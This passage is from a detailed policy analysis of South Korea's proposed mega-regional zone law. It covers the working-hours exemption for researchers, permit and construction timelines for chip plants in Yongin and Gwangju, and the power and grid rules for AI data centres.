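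Sohn's description, which 김 reported as "the top 3 per cent of R&D personnel", could also mean the best-paid 3 per cent of researchers. South Korean companies employ some 430,000 researchers, so this would cover only about 13,000 people. Lawmakers should settle which meaning applies before debating much else, because the two would produce very different laws.

A national income threshold would include a large share of experienced chip researchers. Average pay at Samsung Electronics was about 130 million won in 2024, and SK hynix agreed in 2025 to pay staff a tenth of its operating profit in bonuses, which have grown with the chip boom. An income test would therefore do little to limit the exemption at the companies that want it most. Eligibility would also be unstable, because the same engineer might qualify after a good year for memory chips but not after a bad one.

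An exemption that applied only inside zones in the provinces would not cover most of the researchers in the debate, at least at first, because Samsung and SK hynix do most of their chip research in Gyeonggi and the planned Gwangju plants are for production. The exemption would either help competitiveness less than its supporters hope or create pressure to extend it.

### The employers' case

박 reported that on 20 October six business groups called the labour provisions essential as global competition intensified, and said a law without them might not achieve its purpose. At Lee's meeting three days later, Park Geon-soo of the Korea Semiconductor Industry Association asked for the exemption by the end of the year. Their reasoning is easiest to follow for work with a deadline. If a prototype fails a test shortly before a customer chooses a supplier, the engineers who designed it can usually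 find the fault faster than colleagues who take over for the night.

The groups promised a fair compensation system, including pay changes negotiated by employers and employees, and said they would look for ways to protect employees' health. They did not specify a minimum rest period, maximum week or rate of pay. Such a promise would not bind an individual company unless the law included it.

The industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, wants changes for research, start-ups and advanced industry in general. On 6 August he said the rules should not prevent people from working if they want to, and named China as South Korea's greatest competitor. According to 권, Kim told a story he had heard about an IT company in Chongqing that tried to introduce "996", a schedule of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week. The staff objected that this would make the company less competitive, and ended up working until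 midnight.

The story describes Chinese practice, but Chinese law generally limits overtime to 36 hours a month, and China's Supreme People's Court declared the 996 schedule illegal in 2021. If the South Korean government applied its principle of matching the rules in competitor countries, China's rules would give it no reason to raise South Korea's limit.

The industry ministry argues that the labour exemptions would help companies compete and encourage investment. The labour ministry objects that the exemptions contradict the government's goal of shorter working hours, according to 문. Lee defended the public disagreement on 11 August. He said he had appointed a former union leader to one ministry and a former business executive to the other so that they would argue.

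### The unions' case

South Korea's two large union federations, the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions (KCTU) and the Federation of Korean Trade Unions (FKTU), support the aim of developing the regions but want the labour exemptions taken out of the bill, according to 김 (2026) in *초광역특구 노사정 대화 10차 회의…노동시간 이어 기간제 특례 논의*.

Opponents' main fear is that the exemption would spread. The FKTU warned in July, as quoted by Yi, that once the state allows exceptions to basic protections for the sake of the zones, those exceptions "will inevitably become the norm". The other side's positions lend this fear some support. Kim Jung-kwan regards the 52-hour limit as a problem beyond the chip industry, and the People Power Party wants an exemption for researchers in every industry and region.

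The KCTU adds that four-year temporary contracts, agency work and long hours without overtime pay would not produce good jobs. The law is supposed to draw people to the provinces, but an engineer with full protection in Gyeonggi would need a good reason to move to Gwangju and lose some of it. Higher pay might persuade a well-known researcher, but a technician on a four-year contract has less power to negotiate it.

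Past experience gives the unions some support on fixed-term contracts. In 2009 the government warned that the two-year limit, introduced in 2007, would soon cause mass dismissals, and it proposed a four-year limit, which the Assembly did not adopt. A labour ministry survey that year found that employers had let go about 37 per cent of the workers who reached two years, made almost as many permanent, and kept most of the others on. The survey was done during a recession, so it is only a rough guide to a chip plant in 2030, but it suggests that a longer limit would delay permanent jobs for many people.

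Lee thinks the two sides still differ on health. On 23 October he asked whether anyone could survive 20 hours of research a day for five days. A 2021 study by the World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization found that people who worked at least 55 hours a week had a 35 per cent higher risk of stroke and a 17 per cent higher risk of dying of heart disease than people who worked 35 to 40. The study pooled many occupations, and highly paid researchers may have better medical care and more control over their work than most of the people studied.

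South Korea's own compensation rules treat the link between work and a stroke or heart attack as strong if the patient averaged more than 60 hours a week over the previous 12 weeks, or more than 64 over the previous four. The engineer in the example would exceed the four-week threshold under today's averaging rules. With six-month averaging, she could also exceed the 12-week threshold within a single period, as chip researchers already can under the 2025 permit. A law that exempted people from every limit would therefore allow schedules that the state regards as dangerous.

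### Does the limit hold chipmakers back?

The labour minister, Kim Young-hoon, thinks employers have exaggerated the need for an exemption. In August he said that chip companies were making enormous profits without one and that they would have fallen behind foreign rivals if the limit were the problem. He added that there had been only four applications for special overtime permits, none from SK hynix, 권 reported. NewsTomato reported that he also warned against a repeat of the *yesong* disputes, quarrels at the old Korean court over how long the royal family should wear mourning clothes.

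Four applications is very few for an industry that calls longer hours essential. Companies may have managed by averaging hours and using discretionary work, or they may find permits too slow and uncertain to plan around. If the permits are the obstacle, making them easier to get would solve much of the problem. Kim's figure cannot show which explanation is right, because companies don't record the projects for which they considered a permit and gave up.

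The profits are weaker evidence, because a shortage of memory chips can make companies rich even if a rule slows their research. The comparison between the two chipmakers is more useful. SK hynix took the lead in high-bandwidth memory while Samsung struggled to get its chips approved by Nvidia. Both companies worked under the 52-hour limit, so something else must explain most of that gap.

Employers can cite a survey published in 2024 by the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry, in which about three-quarters of 500 companies with research departments said their research results had declined since the limit took effect. The survey recorded the opinions of managers, who had an interest in the answer, and did not compare patents or products before and after. When unions surveyed some 900 chip researchers in early 2025, about nine in ten opposed an exemption. That survey has the same weakness,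 but it casts doubt on the idea that large numbers of researchers want to work longer than the law allows.

The best Korean study of how working hours affect output concerns an earlier reform, which cut the regular week from 44 hours to 40 in stages from 2004. The economists Park Woo-ram and Park Yoonsoo compared factories that had to adopt the shorter week at different times and found that it raised output per worker by about 1.5 per cent. The factories may have made up for the lost hours by organising their work better. This result may not apply to research teams working to a deadline.

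The effect of the 52-hour limit itself is harder to isolate. The pandemic began less than two years after large companies came under the limit, and it changed working hours, health and demand for chips.

### Rules in Taiwan, Japan and the United States

Of the three countries, only the United States comes close to having no limit. Federal law sets no maximum week for adults. It requires overtime pay after 40 hours but exempts salaried professionals, including most chip engineers. Their main protection against long hours is that they can leave for another employer.

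Taiwan's ordinary limits are about as strict as South Korea's. Overtime may not exceed 46 hours a month, or 54 if the union or the employees' representatives agree, with a maximum of 138 over three months. The three-month limit averages less than 11 hours a week. For certain supervisory and professional jobs, an employer and employee can set other hours in writing, much as the Park bill proposes. But the labour ministry must first approve the type of job, and the local authorities must approve the agreement.

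TSMC, which South Korean employers often cite, sped up its research in 2014 partly by running it around the clock in shifts, which took more engineers but did not depend on each of them working longer. 장 writes that the magazine Hankyoreh 21 spoke to current and former TSMC employees in Taiwan and found support for an old union warning that overworked engineers leave for foreign companies. Interviews can't establish how many leave, but losing engineers would be a serious drawback of longer hours for South Korea.

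Japan has two arrangements that South Korean lawmakers could copy. One exempts the development of new technologies and products from the general limits on overtime, but employers must still pay for the extra hours and reach an agreement with employees' representatives. Researchers who work more than 100 hours of overtime in a month must see a doctor. This is close to what Lee has described, with more freedom over hours and no loss of premium pay.

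Japan's other arrangement, which began in 2019, exempts professionals who earn at least 10.75 million yen a year from the rules on hours and overtime pay. A committee that includes employees' representatives must approve it by a four-fifths majority, and each person must consent and can withdraw. The employer must give at least 104 days off a year and take a further measure to protect health. Only about 1,300 people were working under it five years later. The strict conditions and the easier route for researchers probably kept the number down. The South Korean business groups could make their promise on health much more convincing by accepting conditions like these.

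### The precedent of the Semiconductor Special Act

South Korea had almost the same argument over the Semiconductor Special Act, a law to support the chip industry. The People Power Party, then in government, proposed it in 2024 with an exemption for chip researchers. The DPK had a majority in the Assembly and refused.

Lee, who led the DPK at the time, chaired a debate on the subject in February 2025. He sounded open to letting highly paid experts concentrate their hours if they agreed, but wanted no increase in total hours and no loss of pay. After unions protested, the party went ahead without the exemption. The practical result of the dispute was the labour ministry's longer permit for chip research, which dates from that March. The Assembly passed the act in January 2026 and left the exemption for later discussion.

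Six months later, the DPK was considering the same exemption for its own president's zones. In the headline of an article, 장 asks whether an exemption that was wrong then has become right. The party could answer that the Park bill covers fewer places and has an income limit, though the bill would also cover more industries. The evidence has not changed. Kim Young-hoon has pointed out that the chip industry suffered no obvious damage in the months after the act passed without an exemption. However, research decisions take years to affect sales.

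The DPK could also pass the zone law without the main labour provisions, as it did with the chip act, and deal with permits separately. Lee raised this possibility on 23 October, when he asked whether the government could amend an existing decree or simplify the procedure. Critics replied that he was using a decree to defeat the purpose of the Labor Standards Act, 장 reported. Whether that objection holds depends on what the decree changes. The ministry can issue permits faster or for longer, as it did in 2025, but only the Assembly can abolish the 52-hour limit or extend selective hours to six months, because the act sets both limits.

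### The three-way talks

On 15 September Kim Young-hoon proposed talks between unions, employers and the government on the labour provisions alone. He said the government had not settled its position, Financial News reported. The KCTU accepted two days later. The talks were the first three-way talks to include both federations since 2020, according to the daily Segye Ilbo.

The KCTU wanted the talks to begin without assuming that there would be any exemption, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *주52시간 예외 논의할 ‘메가특구 노사정 대화’ 22일 첫발* (2026). The first working meeting took place behind closed doors on 22 September. That morning, the FKTU and other groups that were about to join the talks protested against the law. *메가특구 노동특례 노사정 대화 첫발…주 1~2회 실무협의* (박, 2026) reported that senior officials would meet once or twice a week and pass major questions to a council of vice-ministers.

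The participants had not yet discussed any exemption in detail when Park introduced the bill on 20 October. The DPK was preparing a rival bill without the provisions, but both federations condemned the party for proposing to weaken labour law in the middle of the talks, Segye Ilbo reported. On 23 October they demanded that it withdraw the bill and return to the principle of dialogue and agreement. Their complaint is reasonable, because employers could now expect to get much of what they wanted from the Assembly if the talks failed, so they had less reason to compromise.

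At Lee's meeting that day, Park Yong-jin, a vice-chair of the Regulatory Rationalization Committee, told the unions that they would trap themselves if they kept building a fortress. He also asked companies not to treat the zones as a gift box for all their old wishes.

On 2 November, after six working meetings, the vice-ministers' council agreed to discuss general aims, housing and training first, then safety, health and working hours, then types of employment, and finally relations between unions and employers. The next day Kim Young-hoon met the KCTU's acting leader, Lee Jae-jin, and confirmed that the bill would go ahead on the basis of an agreement in the talks, according to Segye Ilbo. This went further than the labour ministry's statement of 20 October, reported by Newspim, which promised only to consult the Assembly so that its review could reflect the results. Taken literally, Kim's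 assurance would give the unions a veto, but a minister cannot stop lawmakers from voting.

At the ninth working meeting, on 17 November, the two sides set out their positions on working hours and health and confirmed that they differed, Newspim reported. At the tenth, on 24 November, they continued that discussion and moved on to fixed-term contracts. The labour ministry announced no agreement on either subject and scheduled another meeting for 27 November.

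Union leaders would also have to persuade their members. In the three-way talks of 2020, the KCTU's leadership helped negotiate an agreement on the pandemic, but the federation's delegates voted it down and its president resigned.

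## Would faster permits mean faster building?

The case for the law also depends on how quickly companies can build plants. Financial News reported that Lee promised on 23 October to deal personally with permit problems in the megaprojects and the zones. That will speed up a project only if a permit is holding it up. The delay may instead come from a farmer who hasn't sold the land, a town that hasn't accepted a water pipe, or a company that hasn't decided whether it wants the plant.

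### How an industrial complex is built

A South Korean chip plant normally stands in an industrial complex (산업단지), an area that a developer prepares for factories with roads, power, water and sewers. The land ministry designates national complexes, and provinces and large cities approve most of the others. The work has six main stages:

1. *Choosing the site.* A publicly funded project normally also goes through the preliminary feasibility study, which takes up to about a year.
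2. *Approval.* The developer draws up a plan, completes the environmental impact assessment and consults other offices. This takes around two years when the authorities hurry, and often much longer.
3. *Land compensation.* The developer surveys and values each property and makes the owner an offer. If the owner refuses, a land tribunal can transfer the property at a price it sets. On public housing sites the stage takes three years and eight months, according to Financial News' *LH to Cut Compensation Period for New Housing Sites* (2026).
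4. *Design.* Detailed engineering takes about a year.
5. *Site works and utilities.* Levelling the ground and laying the first pipes and cables takes two to three years on a large site.
6. *Building the plant.* A memory plant needs about two years before its clean room, the dust-free hall where the chips are made, can take machines.

The government aims to cut development time from more than ten years to five, according to 김 (2026), *10년이나 못 기다려"···반도체 메가프로젝트 산단 조성 '5년 승부'*, which covers the meeting of 23 October. The industry ministry's list of chip measures, issued the same day, contained no target, according to 박 (2026), *반도체 공장 인허가·보상·설계 동시에…13개 규제 개선 추진*. Officials have not said when the five years start, or whether they end with a prepared site or a working plant.

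A rough calculation suggests they mean the site. It allows one year for the feasibility study, two years for approval, three years and eight months for compensation, one year for design and two and a half years for site works.

| Schedule | Time until the site is ready |
|---|---|
| Every stage waits for the one before | 10 years 2 months |
| Approval, compensation and design run at the same time | 7 years 2 months |
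| The same, with compensation in two years | 5 years 6 months |
| The same, without a feasibility study | 4 years 6 months |

Running the stages together saves three years but still leaves the project more than two years over the target. The rest has to come from faster compensation and from skipping the feasibility study, and the government is pursuing both without the zone law. LH, the state housing and land developer, plans to cut compensation on housing sites to two years by hiring more staff and doing surveys and valuations in parallel. The cabinet took up the exemption from the feasibility study for the megaprojects' infrastructure on 25 August, Newspim reported. The plant itself would need another two years in every row.

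### The amendment behind the fast track

The land ministry announced the fast track on the same day as the megaprojects. It would serve new "corporate high-tech cities" that combine factories, housing and research on sites companies choose, according to *공장·주거·R&D 하나로…규제 완화한 '기업형 첨단도시' 짓는다* (김, 2026). Its legal basis is an amendment to the Industrial Sites Act that 17 lawmakers filed on 30 July, almost three months before the first zone bill. The first two sponsors are Bok Ki-wang of the DPK and Eom Tae-young of the PPP, so the amendment has the cross-party support that the zone bills lack.

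Under the present act, the developer receives its official status only when the ministry designates the complex, and it can't start buying land before then, according to a summary by the law firm Shin & Kim (법무법인 세종). The amendment would let the ministry choose a provisional developer earlier, and that developer could buy land from any owner willing to sell. If the complex's boundaries later changed through no fault of the developer, the state or the local government could cover the developer's losses.

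The amendment covers only national complexes where companies have already committed large investments. It allows only voluntary land purchases before designation, so an owner who refuses to sell can still delay the project until the developer gains the power to force a sale. The three-year saving in the table is therefore the most that running the stages together could achieve. Early purchases also carry a risk for the public, because officials who have already paid for half the land will find it harder to reject the site after the environmental assessment.

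박 reported that the zone law would extend deemed permits to more of a chip cluster's infrastructure than the Semiconductor Special Act does, if the government designated the cluster as a mega-regional zone. The DPK also wants to change that act so that the cluster's permits count as granted if an office misses its deadline, according to Kong and Hwang. These changes would help most with pipelines and power lines, which cross many jurisdictions and need a permit in each.

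Public complexes of 10 to 20 million square metres have so far been excluded from the simplified approval procedure. The government also wants to include these, which could save up to two years depending on the project, according to 이데일리's *반도체 산단 인허가 최대 2년 단축 추진…대형 공공산단 규제 푼다* (2026). The airfield in Gwangju covers about 8.2 million square metres, so the chip site there would not benefit unless the government added a good deal of surrounding land.

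### SK hynix in Yongin: eight years to a first plant

Yongin, a city south of Seoul, has two chip clusters. SK hynix is building in a general industrial complex at Wonsam. Samsung's plants will be in a national complex at Idong and Namsa, the Electronic Times reported.

SK hynix applied for its site in February 2019 and expected to have it ready around 2022. The first plant's clean room is now due to start operating in February 2027, according to *한경협 "반도체 팹은 속도전인데 도로·용수 더디다"…41건 개선 건의* (권, 2026).

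| Period | Months | Stage | What took the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to March 2021 | 25 | Approval of the complex | Permits, environmental review and a dispute over wastewater |
| March 2021 to November 2022 | 20 | Land purchases and the water permit | Compensation and a dispute over water supply |
| November 2022 to February 2025 | 27 | Most of the site works and utilities | Physical work, during a slump in the chip market |
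| February 2025 to February 2027 | 24 | First plant | Construction |

The wastewater dispute was with Anseong, the city downstream, where farmers worried about the water in their fields. Anseong agreed in January 2021, after receiving promises on water quality and local development, and Yongin approved the complex two months later.

The other dispute was with Yeoju, a city on the Namhan River, from which the plant would draw its water. Yeoju withheld permission for the pipeline for more than a year. It argued that its residents had long faced building restrictions to protect the river and would get nothing from the plant. It granted permission in November 2022 in return for support from the government and SK.

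Yeoju was using the permit to bargain over who would gain from the project. A rule that permits count as granted after a deadline might have ended the delay within months, but it would not have settled that disagreement, and the city might have pressed its claim another way, such as through a lawsuit. Paying Yeoju earlier could have saved the same amount of time.

SK hynix's own finances make the third period harder to interpret. The company lost 7.7 trillion won in 2023 and cut its investment by more than half. The site was not ready until early 2025, so the slump may not have delayed this plant, but SK hynix probably would not have rushed to start building in 2023 even if it could have.

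If approval had taken half as long, SK hynix's plant might have opened a year earlier. Buying all the land during the approval stage could have saved up to 20 months more, if Yeoju had also agreed in time. Together, these generous assumptions would cut the total from eight years to a little over five. However, the amendment would not have helped with the land, because the site is not a national complex.

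### Samsung in Yongin: quicker under existing law

The government announced Samsung's complex in March 2023 and designated it in December 2024, 21 months later and three months ahead of schedule. According to Asia Business Daily's *Yongin Semiconductor Industrial Complex to Begin Construction by Late 2026*, the plan then was to begin compensation in 2025 and site works by the end of 2026, and to have a first plant running in 2030. On that schedule, production starts about seven years after the announcement and more than three years after ground-breaking.

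In July 2026 Moon Shin-hak, the vice-minister of trade and industry, said that securing land for the Yongin complex had taken seven to nine years and that Gwangju should need only two to three (Nam, 2026, *Tight timeline puts southwestern chip cluster plan at risk*). The figure for Yongin can't be right, because the government had announced that complex only three years and four months earlier. Moon may have meant the usual time for a national complex, which the land ministry said in 2024 was about seven years from selection to ground-breaking. The ministry said Yongin would take about half as long.

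The ministry planned to save that time under the existing law. It skipped the preliminary feasibility study, started discussing the environmental assessment early and gave the project priority in every office. This weakens the argument that only a new law can speed up approval, though it also shows how much time officials can save when they choose to. The amendment does address the next delay. LH began negotiating with landowners only in December 2025, a year after designation, and it could have begun with willing sellers much sooner.

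Residents and environmental campaigners sued in 2025 to overturn the approval, partly because they thought the climate assessment was inadequate. A Seoul court ruled against them in January 2026. The lawsuit has not delayed the work so far, because a lawsuit in South Korea does not suspend work unless a court separately orders it.

Weak demand delayed Samsung's fifth plant at Pyeongtaek. Samsung already had land, power and permits when it halted construction in early 2024, and it resumed in late 2025, once AI had made memory scarce. Changing the permit rules would not have shortened the pause. In July 2026, 이데일리 reported that the government had promised to finish the Yongin complex up to seven years early. That schedule also depends on Samsung wanting all the plants by then.

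### What took 42 months

Reports on the zone law often cite a figure of 42 months. 정 wrote in November that public infrastructure was held up by the feasibility test and by permits "that take 42 months each". The figure appears to come from a petition that the Federation of Korean Industries, a lobby for large companies, sent to the government in September.

The petition described a single project, a plant in Cheongju that will clean 35,000 tonnes of sewage a day for reuse by industry. According to 권, construction began 42 months after the project started, and a feasibility study took 15 of those months. The other 27 months presumably included design, budgeting and contracts as well as permits. One plant is not enough to establish an average. The federation wants an 18-month limit for such projects, which would require shortening the other stages even without a feasibility study.

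The broader complaint that public works lag behind private projects is well founded. SK hynix's first plant in Yongin is almost finished, but the plan to improve the main access road passed its preliminary feasibility study only in August. Lorries supplying the first plant will share the old road with construction traffic for the second. Exempting the road from the study would have helped.

Small permits can also slow a plant that is already running. A chip plant may need about 1,800 gas safety inspections a year for newly installed equipment, and each has taken seven days. In August the government decided to cut this to three days and to let builders' own test reports replace some of the checks. It also plans to let large complexes get a separate building permit for each extension, so that one application no longer holds up the next, iNews24 reported. Both changes address delays that companies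 can identify, and neither requires the zone law.

A quick approval can also cause delays later. In November, work stopped on a 3.2 trillion won high-speed railway between Pyeongtaek and Osong because of an error in its environmental assessment. The assessment had passed review even though a table and the text gave opposite conclusions (송, 2026, *환경평가서 오기 하나에…3.2조 평택~오송 공사 중단*). A more careful reviewer could have caught the error before construction began.

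### Kumamoto and Cheongju

Lee wants Gwangju to match the speed of TSMC's plant in Kumamoto. TSMC announced that plant in November 2021 and started building in April 2022. It opened the building in February 2024 and began mass production that December, three years and one month after the announcement.

TSMC broke ground five months after its announcement, while SK hynix took six years to do so in Yongin. Their construction times differ much less. TSMC's building took 22 months from start to opening, and SK hynix expects its much larger one to take 24 months.

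TSMC could start so soon because the site was in an established industrial area beside a Sony chip plant. Sony was a partner in the project and a customer for its chips. The area had plentiful groundwater, suppliers and experienced workers, and nobody had to clear a large new complex first. Japan also promised up to 476 billion yen in subsidies, and the builders worked around the clock. Quick decisions by officials helped, but the site was already nearly ready.

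TSMC's second plant, in the same town as the first, shows how much factors other than permits matter. The company had planned to start construction by the end of 2024 but did not do so until late 2025. It blamed the traffic that the first plant had brought to local roads, and it was also reconsidering what the second plant should make.

In April 2024 SK hynix decided to go ahead with a plant called M15X in Cheongju, and it opened the first clean room there about 18 months later under South Korea's current permit rules. The 18 months don't include the site preparation that the company began in 2022 and then stopped during the slump. SK hynix also already had the land, which is beside other plants it runs. The current permit rules are evidently no great obstacle to building quickly on a prepared site.

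TSMC's experience in Arizona is better evidence for supporters of the zone law. Production there began more than three and a half years after construction started. The company's chairman complained that every step needed a permit and that permits took at least twice as long as in Taiwan. But TSMC also blamed a shortage of skilled workers, and it has not said how many months of delay each problem caused.

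### The Gwangju airfield

The planned site in Gwangju is a working air base that also handles the city's civilian flights, whereas Kumamoto had a ready site and Yongin had farmland. Plans to move the base stalled for more than a decade because no neighbouring area would take it. Muan, a county to the west, became the preliminary choice in April 2026. Its governor demanded that the civilian airport move there first and that the county receive more than 1 trillion won in support. Nam reported that the county promised full cooperation after the chip plants were announced.

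South Korean law makes the move slow, because a local government that wants an air base to leave must build a new one and donate it to the state before it receives the old site. According to Kong and Hwang, the DPK is considering an exception that would let a chip cluster have the land before the new base exists. This would require amending the special act on the Gwangju airfield, which is separate from both the zone bills and the Industrial Sites Act. Under Lee's order of 10 August, reported by The Korea Times, the base's functions are to move to temporary facilities by 2028, so the chip plants would not have to wait for the new base in Muan.

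How soon the first plant can be built depends on the project's *critical path*, the longest chain of steps that must be done one after another. Shortening a step outside that chain doesn't get the plant built sooner.

| Step | Expected time | Could a change in the law shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Muan's consent | Referendum expected around October 2026 | No, though money may help |
| Agreement with the United States, whose air force can use the base | Talks began by July 2026 | No |
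| Moving aircraft and munitions to temporary sites | By 2028 | An airfield amendment would permit the early handover, but the air force still has to find and prepare the sites |
| Designating the complex | About 21 months at Samsung's pace in Yongin | Yes, through faster approval |
| Buying land | Little on the airfield itself | The industrial sites amendment would help mainly around the edges |
| Cleaning the soil and preparing the first plot | At least several months | Hardly |
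| Power and water | City's target is 2028 | Partly, through deemed permits |
| Building the first plant | About 24 months | Hardly |

The amendment would speed up the government's most important chip site, the airfield, less than an ordinary complex on farmland. Compensating landowners is often the slowest stage elsewhere, and the fast track is designed mainly to start it sooner. But the state already owns almost all of the airfield.

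Approval may not be what holds up construction either. If it took as long as Samsung's did in Yongin, a process that began in August 2026 would end around May 2028, shortly before the government expects to clear the airfield. If officials finished a year earlier, the builders would have their permits but the air force would still be using the runway. Faster approval would help only if the air force handed over part of the site early, or if approval would otherwise take much longer in Gwangju than in Yongin.

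Fuel and other chemicals often contaminate the ground at air bases, and nobody can be sure how badly before digging. Cleaning part of Camp Market, a former American base in Incheon, took several years. But the airfield is flat, so the other site work should be easier than in the hills of Yongin.

If the last aircraft leave in September 2028 and the first plot needs only six months of work, construction would start in March 2029. The clean room would be ready in March 2031 at the pace of SK hynix's Yongin plant, or in September 2030 at the pace of M15X. The company would then have to install and test the machines before it could sell any chips.

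Both dates fall after Lee's term ends in June 2030, and well after the DPK's goal of finishing the first plant in 2029. The city also hopes to start construction by the end of 2026 and mass production by 2030. For a clean room to be ready by June 2030 at the Yongin pace, the air force would have to leave the site around the end of 2027, and Samsung or SK hynix would have to start building in June 2028.

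The government could still come close to meeting its deadline by clearing one corner of the base first, if the remaining flights could continue safely beside construction cranes. That depends mostly on the air force, the Americans and the places that agree to take the aircraft. Industry officials told Nam that the present timetable assumed no delays at any step, and they asked for more flexibility. Because the deadline is tied to the end of a presidency, each of these parties also has a reason to demand more as 2030 approaches.

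## Electricity, water and AI data centres

Builders can finish an AI data centre in two or three years, but the high-voltage line that feeds a large one can take more than ten. Electricity is therefore likely to limit the biggest projects more than permits do. Data centres already have their own law, so they depend less on the zone bills than chip plants do.

### The AI Data Centre Special Act

The National Assembly passed the AI Data Centre Special Act (AI데이터센터특별법) on 7 May 2026, merging six bills from the ruling party and the opposition. The government promulgated it on 9 June, and it takes effect on 10 March 2027, according to *비수도권 50MW 이하 AIDC 전력평가 면제...지원 기준 구체화* (박, 2026). The science ministry published a draft enforcement decree on 20 November and is taking comments until 30 December.

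The act lets a developer send a single application to the science minister instead of going to each office. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, the application covers the building permit, the consultation on energy use and the grid impact assessment, among others. The offices still decide, but if an office has not refused a permit by the end of its legal review period, the permit counts as granted the next day. The period is 150 days for the grid impact assessment and 90 days for the energy consultation.

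Under the draft decree, the ministry has 7 days to pass on an application, the offices have 10 days to check the papers, and the ministry then has 30 days for its own review. The National AI Strategy Committee must also approve the application before the offices begin. A science ministry official told a seminar in September that the permits would take no more than 150 days, iNews24 reported. If that period starts only after these steps, the whole process could take 197 days, or about six and a half months, plus the wait for the committee.

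Lawmakers added the committee's approval as a safeguard after critics objected to the time limit, according to 비즈한국's *Special Act on AI Data Centers Passes National Assembly*. Civic groups still fear that busy offices will let applications through unread, including those that need a fire safety check. Data centres keep large batteries for power cuts, and in September 2025 a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon shut down hundreds of public services. Lawmakers could exempt fire safety from automatic approval without slowing most other permits.

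Chae Hyun-il of the DPK and nine colleagues have proposed requiring large data centres to also get approval from the local mayor or governor, who would first have to consult residents, according to 최 (2026), in *AIDC 특별법 시행 넉 달 전인데 '지자체장 허가' 개정안 추진?*. Chae represents part of Yeongdeungpo, a crowded district of Seoul with four data centres and nine more on the way. The industry objects that the amendment sets no size threshold and no deadline. The present act allows but does not require the government to set rules for consulting residents. The amendment would address a real gap, but a new permit is a burdensome way to do so.

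### How the grid impact assessment works

A large electricity user must pass a *grid impact assessment* (전력계통영향평가) before connecting to the grid. It applies to facilities that contract for 10 megawatts or more. The government started it as a pilot in August 2024, because data centres were crowding into areas where the grid was short of capacity, and brought in permanent rules on 16 November 2026. The Electronic Times set out the scoring:

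| Part | Criterion | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Spare capacity to supply the site | 25 |
| Technical | How hard it would be to create more | 20 |
| Technical | The applicant's measures to limit the effect on supply | 10 |
| Non-technical | How far the area meets its own power needs | 10 |
| Non-technical | Economic and social benefits | 10 |
| Non-technical | Fit with electricity policy | 10 |
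| Non-technical | Contribution to national policy | 10 |
| Non-technical | Stability of the project | 5 |

Assessors then add or subtract up to 15 points according to whether the project spreads demand across the country. The pass mark is 70, but data centres in the capital region have needed 75 since 16 November. A project that scored 65 before the adjustment could therefore pass with 80 or fail with 50.

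During the pilot, data centre developers chose 64 sites outside the capital region, with 7 gigawatts of demand, and 28 inside it, with 1.9 gigawatts. (One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Almost four-fifths of the new demand was outside the region, although most existing data centres are in or near Seoul. The assessment is probably part of the reason, but since 2023 the state-run grid operator, KEPCO, has also been able to refuse large new customers where the grid is weak.

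Data centre companies complain that the higher pass mark singles out their industry. They have a point, since the government is also promising the chip plants in Yongin 15 gigawatts, about eight times what data centres sought in the whole capital region during the pilot.

Companies have applied for far more power than they are likely to use. By June 2026 applications had reached 67.4 gigawatts, 93 per cent of it for data centres (최, 2026, *AIDC '알박기' 막아야”…전력계통평가 신청 물량 93%가 데이터센터*). The total is more than two-thirds of the country's record peak demand of about 97 gigawatts. KEPCO judged in a first review that it could supply 39.9 gigawatts, but only 7 had been through the full assessment. Some applicants may be reserving a place on the grid, which would keep out companies that are ready to build.

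### From October's measures to November's draft

On 23 October the government said it was considering a partial exemption from the assessment for data centres in regions with spare power. Four weeks later, the draft decree exempted every AI data centre outside the capital region that contracts for up to 50 megawatts. Officials had considered 100 megawatts but worried about the effect on local grids, according to 강 (2026), in *비수도권 AIDC 50㎿ 이하 전평 면제…인정 기준도 구체화*. In October officials had justified the exemption by citing spare power in the regions, but neither account of the draft mentions a test of whether the local grid has any.

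The exemption will matter to small operators but hardly affect the megaprojects. In the pilot, sites outside the capital region averaged 109 megawatts, more than twice the 50-megawatt limit. Companies would need 168 exempt data centres to reach the 8.4 gigawatts planned for the first phase. Ten exempt centres could together draw 500 megawatts from the same part of the grid, and KEPCO would have to identify this combined demand when it signed the supply contracts.

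Larger projects would get a shorter assessment. Megaprojects and data centres that apply for bundled permits would move to the front of the queue. Those inside special AI data centre zones, created by the same act, would face only the technical part, whatever their size. This seems sensible, because the technical part assesses whether the grid can cope, while much of the rest concerns whether the project suits government policy. To discourage hoarding, the draft also requires developers to name a construction date within a year of registering. What they would lose if they missed it is less clear.

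The October measures also covered parking. South Korean building rules set the number of parking spaces by floor area, although data centres mostly house machines. The government said it would exclude server rooms and cooling and power equipment from the calculation, which could cut the requirement to about a third, 김 reported. The November draft instead cuts the requirement by 20 per cent and lets provinces cut it by up to another 50 per cent. If the two cuts are added together, a building that now needs 100 spaces could need as few as 30. This will save developers some land and money, but parking rules have probably stopped few gigawatt projects.

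### What a mega-regional zone would add

The menu exemptions would also be open to data centres in a mega-regional zone, but several would be of little use. Data centres have few staff, so reserved flats matter less to them, and higher density matters less where land is cheap. Regional subsidies and a shorter environmental impact assessment could be more useful, especially to the developer of a large site. The most useful provision may be the combined processing of permits for power facilities, if it appears in the final text, because a data centre cannot open without a substation, even if it has its own permit.

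Suspensions requested by companies could have a larger effect. The data centre bill originally let operators outside the capital region buy electricity directly from gas-fired power plants. The Assembly's judiciary committee removed this provision because tying gas plants to particular sites could make the national grid harder to run, according to Shin & Kim. The act allows direct purchases only from renewable generators. Unless the zone law prevents it, a company could ask officials to suspend this restriction and so obtain the gas exemption that lawmakers rejected a few months earlier.

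AI data centre zones would remain under the science ministry, separate from mega-regional zones. A developer who wanted the lighter grid assessment and the regional subsidies might need to be in both types of zone.

### How much electricity the plans need

The climate and energy minister, Kim Sung-whan, promised on 29 June to supply the planned projects on time, 이 (2026), in *[메가프로젝트] 기후장관 "서남권 반도체 공장에 전력 6.3GW·용수 65만톤 적기 공급*, reported. The official figures add up as follows:

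| Project | Gigawatts |
|---|---|
| Four chip plants in Gwangju | 6.3 |
| AI data centres, first phase | 8.4 |
| Chip plants in Yongin | 15.0 |
| *Subtotal* | *29.7* |
| Further AI data centres by 2035 | 10.0 |
| **Total** | **39.7** |

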